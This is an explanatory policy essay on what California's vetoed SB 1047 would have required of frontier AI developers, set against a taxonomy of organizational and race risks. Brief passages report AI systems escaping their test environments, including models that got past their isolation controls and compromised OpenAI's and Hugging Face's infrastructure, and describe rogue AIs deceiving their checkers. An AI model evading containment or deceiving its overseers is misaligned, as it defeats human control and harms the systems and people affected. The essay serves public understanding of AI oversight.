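# Organizational and race risks in California's SB 1047: what each provision would have reached

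## What SB 1047 was, and what organizational and race risks are

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the most expensive AI models. The state legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Some of its ideas reappeared in a 2025 state law and in recommendations that a California agency published in November 2026.

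State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed an early version 32 to 1. Amendments in August dropped a planned regulatory division, among other changes. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate agreed to it on August 29, according to the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, the last event in its history on CalMatters' tracking page, *SB 1047* (2024). He called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

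In Sacramento, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that promotes it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, the bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action (an economic-policy advocacy group) and Encode Justice (a youth-led group that campaigns on AI). Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it. The Action Fund is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, had published a widely read taxonomy of AI catastrophes with two colleagues the year before. Comparing the bill with that taxonomy is therefore a fair but not neutral test of whether it did what people close to one of its sponsors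 thought necessary.

The bill mainly placed duties on the developer, the person or company that performed the initial training of a covered model or a large enough later round of fine-tuning (further training on additional data). In the main case, a covered model was one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost above $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, $500 million or more in damage, or comparably grave harm that a covered model caused or materially enabled in one of several listed ways. Before training, the developer had to have cybersecurity protections, a means of shutting the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. Later duties included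 yearly outside audits and signed statements of compliance. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and let employees take their concerns to the state.

Much of this concerns how a company behaves rather than what a model can do. The committee's analysts described the first step as a duty to create "good governance programs", and they opened their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that those companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The findings at the start of the enrolled bill cover only the weapons that AI might help people create and access to computing power for academics and startups. They don't mention company culture or competition between developers. The legislature therefore passed a text that regulated organizations without explaining how organizations fail, which the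 taxonomy does explain.

### Four sources of catastrophe

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers into four categories by cause. Malicious use is when people intentionally use AI to cause harm. They open with the cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people, and they worry that an AI system able to guide amateurs through making a pathogen would greatly increase the number of people capable of such an attack. Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against human interests. Such a system might exploit a flaw in the measure its makers use to reward it, seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or deceive the people who check it. They consider rogue AIs the most technical of the four problems.

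The other two causes lie with people and institutions, and neither requires anyone to intend harm. In an AI race, competition between states or companies pushes each side to build and deploy systems faster than it would like. Organizational risks are accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them.

SB 1047 instead defines critical harm by outcome. Suppose a thief copies a model from a careless developer and a terrorist then uses it to build a weapon. Under the bill, this is one critical harm, but under the taxonomy it has at least three causes: the terrorist's malice, the developer's weak security, and perhaps the commercial rush that led the developer to spend too little on security. Hendrycks and colleagues describe almost exactly this chain, in which a race leads a company to save on information security, the model leaks, and malicious use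 becomes more likely. A legislature can try to intervene at any point in such a chain, but it is often hard to tell from a provision's wording which point it addresses.

The authors also loosely rank the dangers. In their view, if an existential catastrophe (one from which humanity could not recover) ever happens, the likeliest reason will be that nobody managed to halt the race to build AI. They give arguments for this but no estimate. If they are right, a law that fixed every safety department in California but left the competition between companies unchanged would still miss the larger part of the danger.

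### How organizations produce accidents

Three of the best-known disasters in the paper involved little or no competition. The space race had mostly faded by January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger exploded. At Chernobyl, a state project, an ill-prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In 1979, a procedural failure and poor maintenance of biosecurity systems let anthrax spores escape from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Removing competition would not have prevented these accidents, which is why organizational risk is treated as a separate category.

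Complexity is one cause of accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, which Hendrycks and colleagues draw on, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in sufficiently complex systems because nobody can foresee all the ways the parts interact. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, operators did not notice that a valve was closed because a maintenance tag covered its position lights. AI developers understand their models much less well than nuclear engineers understood their reactors. New abilities can appear in a model without warning as training scales up, and faults can stay hidden for a long time. Amateurs, for example, learned to beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a weakness that nobody had known about. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that developers should rely less on preventing every accident and put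 more effort into keeping small ones from growing.

How well it manages this depends on people. An organization has a safety culture when its members treat safety as a goal rather than a constraint on their real work. Its leaders are visibly committed to safety, and staff can raise problems without fear of punishment. Without that culture, formal safeguards may provide very little protection. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, disclosed that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. In a less dangerous case that involved AI, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a training run meant to make a model helpful. The run continued overnight without anyone stopping it, and the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

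AI companies can also mistake general improvements in their models for improvements in safety. Training a model to satisfy its users makes it less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety, but also makes it better at planning and writing code, and so potentially more dangerous. A company that reports only the reduction in toxic language misleads its readers, even if the report is accurate. The paper calls the deliberate or careless overstatement of safety work "safetywashing" and recommends that companies measure safety relative to capability and give figures for both.

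The evidence for this account is a collection of disasters, which are easy to explain afterwards. The paper does not count the organizations that had the same bad habits and no accident. What researchers call high reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, provide a comparison group of sorts. They run hazardous systems for long periods without catastrophe, and their staff report every mistake, study near misses and rehearse for surprises. The paper cautions that these practices would not solve every safety problem in AI. Its account is best read as a list of mechanisms that have operated at least once in other industries, and it cannot show how often they operate in AI companies.

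Their remedies for organizations run to about ten, and they differ a good deal in how far a legislature could impose them. Some are procedures that an outsider could verify:

- Outside "red teams" attack a system to find its flaws before release.
- The company makes a positive case for the safety of a model before training it, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.
- Access widens in stages, so that problems surface while few people have the model.
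- A chief risk officer reviews decisions to train or deploy, and an internal audit team reports directly to the board.
- Security against theft rises with the danger of the model, eventually to the level of the best government agencies.

They also call for written response plans, internal review of research before publication, and designs in which several independent safeguards must fail before harm occurs. They suggest that at least 30 percent of a company's research scientists should work on safety.

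The paper includes a short story that serves as a warning about such lists. In it, an AI company employs a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. The officer objects that the safeguards are too weak for the next model, but the other executives answer that competitors do even less, and the officer reluctantly signs. A hacker then uses the released model to get further into a bank's network than any hacker had before. The company blocks that particular kind of help and changes nothing fundamental. When the officer objects again, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, silenced by a non-disparagement agreement, and the company appoints someone more agreeable. The story is invented and proves nothing about real companies. But the company in it meets every legal requirement, which illustrates a difficulty for any law like SB 1047.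 A statute can create the post of risk officer far more easily than it can make a company listen to the officer.

### Races, and causes without a culprit

The risk officer's colleagues justified themselves by pointing at competitors, which is where organizational risk begins to overlap with race risk. Race risk is the risk that competition leads developers to spend less on safety than each would choose if the others did the same. It can arise even if none of the companies is reckless, and all of them may want to do more testing than they do.

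In an example of this mechanism with invented numbers, two developers each decide whether to spend three more months testing a model. Testing costs a company 4 and is worth 5 to it and 5 to its rival, since a disaster at either one would hurt both. If one company tests while the other releases its model at once, the company that tests also loses 8 worth of customers to its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
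|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 5 + 5 − 4 = 6 | 5 − 4 − 8 = −7 |
| Company releases at once | 5 + 8 = 13 | 0 |

The company does better by releasing at once, whatever the rival does. It gets 13 instead of 6 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of −7 if the rival also releases at once. The rival reasons the same way, so both get 0, although both would prefer the 6 they would get if both tested. Good character at one company doesn't change this, because testing alone gives the worst result. A rule that binds both companies changes the outcome, but some of the pressure to release at once returns if a third competitor stays outside the rule.

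This is roughly why Hendrycks and colleagues put safety regulation first among their remedies for races, since under a common standard a company no longer loses ground by being careful. Their condition is that the rules favor companies with higher safety standards, not those with more money and better lawyers. Their other proposals include documentation of training data, human control over important decisions (nuclear launch above all), AI tools for defense against cyberattacks, and international agreements with verification. The most ambitious is public control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint international laboratory modeled on CERN, the European center for particle physics. Most of these proposals are beyond the power of any one state, but California could plausibly set a common standard for the companies within its reach.

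The idea that danger can come from the situation and not from any one actor is older than the taxonomy. Discussions of AI risk have often used two categories, summarized in the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*: accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses a system for a malicious purpose. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that some dangers fit neither category. For instance, AI might unsettle nuclear deterrence even when every system works as designed and no one intends harm. They proposed a third perspective, structure, which concerns the conditions under which people decide. These include whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between safety and performance, and whether it makes a competition look as if only one winner can survive. Race risk is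 structural in this sense, while organizational risk mostly belongs with accidents.

Real cases are harder to classify. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within months of each other, killing 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the crashes to competition, arguing that rivalry with Airbus and time pressure led Boeing to introduce new flight-control software without adequate testing or pilot training. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the same crashes as an ordinary example of accidents in the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, and observes that people do blame Boeing for them. He would reserve "structural" for cases in which no particular person or organization was in the wrong.

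Both descriptions can be true of the same crash, but a legislator would respond to each differently. If Boeing was at fault, duties and penalties aimed at Boeing make sense. But if any manufacturer in Boeing's position would have hurried, a penalty after the fact does little unless it is large and certain enough to change the incentives for the whole industry. It is practical to consider pressure from rivals separately from a company's internal failures when judging a law, even though such pressure often causes those failures.

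### Six failures and three questions

These accounts yield six failures specific enough to compare with the text of a statute. The first five are organizational, and the last arises from races.

| Failure | What it would look like at an AI developer | Remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Managers override their own safety rules | The company sets a limit in advance and waives it when a launch is due | A risk officer reviews major decisions, and it is clear who answers for them |
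| Bad news does not reach those who could act | Engineers see a danger; directors and officials hear nothing, or a softened version | Open communication without retribution; internal auditors who report to the board |
| Accidents and near misses teach nothing | Staff patch the fault that showed itself and leave its cause alone | Reporting and study of all anomalies; response plans |
| Security and internal controls are weak | A thief can copy the model, or one mistake can redirect a training run unnoticed | Security in proportion to the danger; separation of duties; layered safeguards |
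| Nobody independent checks the company's claims | The only evidence that a model is safe is the developer's own statement | Outside red teams and security audits |
| Rivals' pressure cuts safety margins | The company shortens its tests because a competitor is about to release | Common safety standards; coordination between countries |

The list leaves out complexity itself, which legislation cannot eliminate. It also leaves out misbehavior by AI systems, except where a company's conduct lets it start or spread.

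A provision may mention one of these failures without addressing it. Three questions help to tell the difference: whether the provision would reveal the failure, whether it would require someone to correct it, and whether it would penalize neglect.

The Challenger launch shows how much the answers can differ. The shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, keeping up the pace of launches had come to outweigh safety, and the mission went ahead despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. The answer depends on which of three hypothetical rules had been in force that morning.

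Under one rule, any engineer may send a written objection to an inspector outside the program. Someone beyond the launch team would then have learned of the evidence, but the inspector could have filed the letter while the countdown continued, so the rule passes on the first question and fails on the other two. A second rule bars any launch until a named official has answered every open objection in writing, so somebody has to act. It still depends on engineers who are willing to object, and an official under pressure can write a bad answer. The last rule imposes a heavy fine after any fatal accident caused by negligence. Managers who fear the fine may take more care months ahead, but on the morning of the launch nobody would have learned of the evidence because of this rule, and it would not have stopped the launch.

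In the Challenger case, the evidence already existed, so the main thing missing was an obligation to act on it. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know that the valve was closed, so the first question would have mattered more. Who receives the information also matters, because a company director can halt a project and an attorney general can sue, but a newspaper reader can do neither. The third question is hardest to apply to pressure from rivals, because a company that cuts back its tests to keep up may not have been negligent by its industry's standards.

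### The later California measures

After the veto, California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, but they do not have to hire an outside auditor. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control.

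In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (the GovOps report), which recommends stronger state law. Newsom had ordered the report in response to cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Four experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Its proposals include state safety standards, continuing independent oversight and a power to order emergency shutdowns. They were not yet law when the podcast host Wiblin discussed them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, shortly before the legislature's return on December 7.

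## Which companies, models and activities the bill covered

Under SB 1047, a company had to work out for itself, before each large training run, whether the model would meet the definitions in section 22602 of the bill. The bill created no license and no register of companies. Nearly all the bill's duties depended on the model meeting those definitions, so a company whose model fell just short had almost no duties under it, however badly the company behaved.

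### The definitions

The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, and the estimate only had to be reasonable. A company with cheaper computing of its own therefore could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs.

A model had to meet both thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost. The two are equivalent at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. Below that price, the cost threshold is harder to meet, because $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, for example, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to qualify. Cheaper computing would therefore not have drawn smaller companies into the bill.

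The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the compute threshold by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, subject to approval by a new state board. The dollar threshold could have changed only with inflation, and analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that only the legislature could alter it otherwise. So the agency could have raised the compute threshold, but it could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous that model was. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds itself, while California's later SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment.

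Fine-tuning a covered model would also have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, that much computing costs $15 million. At that price, a firm that spent $16 million fine-tuning another company's covered model would have become the developer of a new one. A firm that spent $12 million would have made a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to account for such derivatives in its tests and safeguards. Unmodified copies, and copies combined with other software, also counted as derivatives.

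A firm that spent $1 million fine-tuning a covered model would apparently have made neither a new covered model nor a covered model derivative, because the enrolled text from the California Legislature counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This is odd, since a cheap round of fine-tuning could remove a model's safeguards. The June version that the committee analyzed had no such minimum, so the gap may be a drafting slip. It would have mattered less than it first appears, because developers had to account for later modifications of any cost in their tests, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally.

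A developer could be a person, a company or any other private body, but not a government agency. A business that only used someone else's covered model was not a developer. A developer did not have to be based in California, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the rules would apply to any company doing business in the state. The main duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

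The bill's definition of critical harm had four parts:

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.
- A model acting with limited human oversight does damage on the same scale, through conduct that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
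- Some other harm to public safety is comparably severe.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from a larger software system to which the covered model had not materially contributed. The harm also had to result from the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model. The word "storage" matters for organizational risk because it covers a developer that never released its model but failed to stop a thief from copying it.

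### Training, evaluation and internal use

Some duties began before training, but the developer had to assess a model for critical harm only before releasing it or using it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model. The bill's strongest rule banned any such release or use if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Using a model only to comply with state or federal law was also exempt from both rules.

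This wording extended the ban to internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model for work other than training or evaluating it. In June, according to the committee's summary, the ban had applied only to commercial or public use and release. The final text exempted only the training and evaluation of the model in question, so a company would have had to assess a covered model before using it to write code or generate data for its successor. The word "exclusively" would have made it hard to present such work as a test.

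SB 1047's ban exempted evaluation because nobody can assess a model without running it. But evaluation can itself be dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models ran with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The ban would have reached such a test only if a court found it was not "reasonable", a word the bill left undefined. The duties that began before training and the duty to report incidents would still have applied.

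California's November 2026 recommendations would close some of this gap. They call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

### Three companies

Three invented companies show how the definitions would have worked. All of them pay 50 cents per 10^18 operations.

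The first is a careless company whose best model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $60 million. The company keeps the model on a poorly protected server and ignores its own testing rules. The model meets the compute test but not the cost test, so the company has none of a developer's duties under the bill. The bill's whistleblower protection would not have helped its staff either, because it bound only developers of covered models. If the company planned a $105 million successor, it would have needed a safety and security protocol in place before training began.

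A company might have one covered model, trained for $150 million, and ten smaller models that cost $20 million each to train. The bill would have covered $150 million of the company's $350 million in training spending and required no tests of the ten smaller models. If the company used the covered model to generate training data for the others, it would have had to assess the covered model first. The smaller models would still not have counted as derivatives, because they were not copies of it. Employees could have warned the state about any of the eleven models, since the whistleblower clause extended to models below the threshold.

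The last company is a research lab with a $400 million model that it has no plans to release. It evaluates the model for 90 days and on day 91 starts using it to design the next one. By then the lab would have had to assess the model, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have barred the lab from starting the design work. The lab would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement by day 121. It would not have had to send yearly statements after that, because the bill required those only while a model was in commercial or public use.

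SB 1047 handled the case of the research lab best, at least on paper. Although few outsiders would know that the lab's model existed, the bill would have required the lab to check the model before relying on it. But the lab would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general might not have heard about the work until a month after it began.

### The dispute over thresholds

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the threshold because smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. The first objection is that the bill covered too little and the second is that it covered too much, so lowering the threshold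 would address the first but make the second worse.

Supporters of the bill answered both objections. On use, the blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that letting companies develop dangerous systems unsafely and then restricting their uses would fail, because nobody could enforce the restrictions on users or on the systems themselves. On size, the committee's analysts pointed out that a $100 million threshold spared startups. The technical case for such thresholds is that the amount of computing used in training roughly predicts what a model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can also track the resources training requires, and that the burden falls on the large companies best able to bear it. But he adds that the practice of improving models through ever larger initial training runs seemed to be ending, which would undermine rules that depend on it.

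Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) illustrate that objection in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although the outside estimate of its size that they cite may be wrong. Such models also perform better when they have more computing power while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out. The example only partly supports Newsom's point about small models, since o1-mini was a general model from a leading company and nobody had shown that it could cause a catastrophe.

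It is also hard to decide which operations to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computing that produced artificial training data, or the part of a failed run that it had to repeat. SB 1047 did not settle these questions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that leaving out repeated computation and discarded branches of work would let developers avoid oversight of large parts of a project.

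They propose regulating the company instead. In their sample wording, the law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They think AI resembles banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. The danger from AI often depends on how a company runs, stores and combines its models. For example, a developer might have one highly capable model that contains no secrets about biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but they might be if used together.

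A company could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing itself into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to see through such arrangements, and that so few companies work at this level that an attempt would be obvious. They concede that their approach might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies, and say they have no very good answer for the risks behind the frontier.

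California's next law combined the two approaches. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewards), and the definition has no cost test. The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must still report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the models they release. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law.

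Other proposals determine coverage more by the characteristics of the company. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would apply to a company that spent at least $100 million over the past year, including at least $5 million on one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A proposed California ballot measure, which the state's Legislative Analyst’s Office (2026) reviewed, would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in the state and meet scale thresholds.

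Applied to the three invented companies, with some further assumptions about their finances, the rules give quite different results.

| | Careless company | Company with eleven models | Research lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive model | $60 million | $150 million | $400 million |
| Yearly research spending | $250 million, half of it on computing | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Yearly revenue | $200 million | $3 billion | $20 million |
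| SB 1047 | Not covered | Covered for one model and its derivatives | Covered, including internal research |
| SB 53 | Lighter duties | Full duties, for models above 10^26 operations | Lighter duties |
| Michigan bill | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| $1 billion in research spending | Not covered | Covered as a company | Covered as a company |

A revenue test can miss the research lab, which lives on investors' money and sells almost nothing. SB 53 requires large developers to manage the risks of internal use and to send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The lab has neither duty unless an affiliate's revenue puts it over the threshold. SB 1047 would have covered it, and so would a test based on spending. The state's advisers have since recommended that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters'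 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

California still has to settle how widely SB 53 applies in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape for years how the state manages AI risk.

### What a model threshold misses

Ball and Ramakrishnan name three organizational failures that rules about models would not address, though SB 1047's text addresses these failures somewhat better than they suggest. In one, a developer fails to protect a valuable training method, and a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to build its own models. SB 1047 would have missed this because its security duty covered the developer's models but not its training methods. In another, an insider sabotages the company's safety systems. The bill required protection against misuse of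 a covered model, including misuse by staff, but it would not have covered sabotage unconnected to such a model.

In the remaining example, a company quietly abolishes an internal check on its own conduct. If the check was part of the safety protocol for a covered model, the company would have had to publish the change within 30 days, though it could have redacted some details. If the check existed only in a board resolution or as a custom, the bill would not have required the company to tell anyone.

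A model triggered the bill's requirements, but many of them concerned the organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which one large model brings a company's wider practices under the law, and SB 1047 partly did this. A company with one covered model would probably not have limited careful security to that model, since the same staff, networks and managers usually serve the rest of the company too. A model threshold can therefore indirectly catch weak security and managers who override their own rules. This is an inference about how companies work, and nothing in the bill required them to extend the same care to the rest of their work.

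SB 1047 would not have covered a company that never reached its threshold. For a company that did, coverage would have come late, because an organization forms its habits over years of smaller projects. A company that learned to ignore warnings while training $60 million models would have first become subject to the bill just before its first $100 million run, when those habits would be hardest to change. A $1 billion spending test would often apply even later. Of the rules compared here, only the Michigan bill would have fully covered this company, but it would also have burdened much smaller developers, which California's legislators wanted to avoid.

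## The safety and security protocol and the officers answerable for it

SB 1047 would have required a company to write its own safety and security protocol before beginning its first $100 million training run. The bill defined this as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing a covered model's risks throughout its life. The protocol would have had to make compliance a condition of training, running or keeping the model, or giving outsiders access to it. Most of the steps in section 22603 concern people, approvals and records more than software.

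| Step | When | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | Before training | Technical and organizational |
| Be able to shut the model down | Before training | Mainly technical |
| Write the protocol, with its tests, safeguards and conditions for shutdown | Before training | Technical and organizational |
| Set a procedure for changing the protocol | Before training | Organizational |
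| Make senior staff responsible for compliance | Before training | Organizational |
| Publish a redacted copy | Before training, and within 30 days of a material change | Organizational |
| Review the protocol and the safeguards | Every year | Organizational |
| Send the attorney general a signed statement | Within 30 days of first release or internal use, then yearly while the model is in public use | Organizational |

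### What the protocol had to contain

SB 1047 listed nine requirements for the protocol. One required the developer to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy its duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company with a weak protocol would therefore have broken the law even if it followed the protocol fully. But no official would have had to approve the protocol before training began, so any dispute over its quality would have come later, probably in court.

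The most important requirement for outsiders was that the protocol state its rules objectively and in enough detail for "the developer or a third party to readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. A promise to test thoroughly for biological risks would fail this requirement. A company would probably meet it by requiring three outside virologists to each spend 40 hours trying to get instructions for a dangerous pathogen from the model, and by committing not to release the model if any of them succeeded.

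The bill required the tests to cover both the model and its derivatives. The company had to explain how the tests addressed later modifications, such as fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, and the possibility of someone using the model to create another dangerous one. It also had to describe its safeguards in detail. Separately from the protocol, it needed administrative, technical and physical security that took account of sophisticated attackers.

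A full shutdown would have meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative that the developer controlled. Developers would not have needed a way to recall stolen copies or other people's copies of openly released models. British members of Parliament heard evidence in 2026 that developers cannot reliably recall some widely copied models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. When shutting a model down, the developer would also have had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

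The protocol would have had to describe in detail when the company would order a shutdown, but the company would have chosen the conditions. For example, it could have promised a shutdown whenever a model was running on a machine that nobody had assigned to it and the engineer on duty could not stop it within an hour, or only if the chief executive concluded that critical harm was imminent. The rule about objective wording would have made the second promise hard to defend. But a state official who disagreed with the chief executive could not have ordered a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to ask a court for one.

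### The people in charge

The developer had to ensure that staff implemented the protocol "as written", partly by making senior personnel responsible for employees' and contractors' compliance and for monitoring and reporting on implementation. The bill did not specify how senior these personnel should be, whom they should report to or whether they could delay a release. Only the audit clause addressed their power, by requiring auditors to assess their "designation and empowerment".

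The bill did not require a safety budget, a board safety committee, any measure of safety culture, or the chief risk officer and internal auditors that Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed. There is a case for leaving these out, because a company can meet a staffing quota by giving people new job titles, and a court would struggle to judge a company's culture. But as a result, the bill made somebody responsible for safety without giving that person any authority over a launch.

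Every year the company would have had to review the protocol internally, in light of industry practice and the model's changing abilities, and revise it if necessary. It would also have had to conduct a broader internal review of its safeguards and policies.

The yearly statement put an executive on record. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it, and it had to cover four matters:

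- what critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and how serious they could be
- the outcome of the assessment made before release or internal use
- the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent critical harm even if everyone complied with it
- how the signer had verified compliance, including the documents reviewed, the tests performed and contact details for any outsiders relied on

The last item addresses a common failure in which subordinates soften bad news in a report and an executive signs it without asking questions. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have had to admit that or lie to the attorney general. However, the bill did not require an oath, penalize careless signers separately, or make the company publish the statement.

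### An unfinished test ten days before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a covered model in ten days. Its protocol requires a test of whether cheap fine-tuning can remove the model's refusal to help with biological weapons. The test will take another 25 days, and a competitor is about to release a similar model. The company has so far used its own model only for training and evaluation.

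The company could have postponed the launch by 15 days. Launching on time under the existing protocol would have been unlawful, because the company would not have been implementing the protocol as written. The managers therefore propose an amendment that lets the company finish the test after release if a shorter version finds no problem.

The company's own procedure for changes would have determined whether an amendment to the safety and security protocol passed. The bill required the protocol to describe this procedure in detail, but it did not require a waiting period, a board vote or the consent of anyone responsible for safety. A company could therefore have required written approval from its head of safety, who could then block the amendment, or allowed its head of product to make the change by email the same afternoon managers asked for it.

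The amended protocol would still have had to meet the nine requirements. Deleting the only test of fine-tuning would have violated the bill, because the protocol had to describe how the company assessed later modifications. Shortening the test would have been harder to object to. The company would also have had to assess the model before release, whatever its protocol required, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The managers could not have removed these duties by amending the protocol, but they would have been the first to judge whether the shorter test satisfied them.

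Outsiders would have learned of the change late. If the managers had approved it on day 0 and released the model on day 10, the company would have had until day 30 to publish a material change. It could also have redacted details to protect public safety or trade secrets, such as those of a biological weapons test. The signed statement would have been due by day 40. If the company had already been using the model internally, its first statement might have been due before anyone proposed the change.

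The unredacted file had to show each revision and its date, but not who had approved the change or why. The attorney general could ask to see the file. An investigator could therefore have established that the company relaxed a test ten days before a launch, but probably not until after the launch unless an employee reported it.

Nobody would have had to sign the amendment unless the company's own procedure required it. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed the later statement and could truthfully have certified compliance with the protocol as amended. An honest account of the risk that the protocol was insufficient should have included the unfinished test, but the bill did not expressly require the signer to list recent changes.

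### What companies have done under similar rules

SB 53 has put a weaker version of this system into practice. Large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish, according to a California State Assembly summary. They must also review those frameworks at least once a year and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

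The California Legislature justified *California SB 53* (2025) partly by finding that not all developers' voluntary reports were "consistent and sufficient". But while the bill was pending, analysts for the California State Assembly noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for developers' plans.

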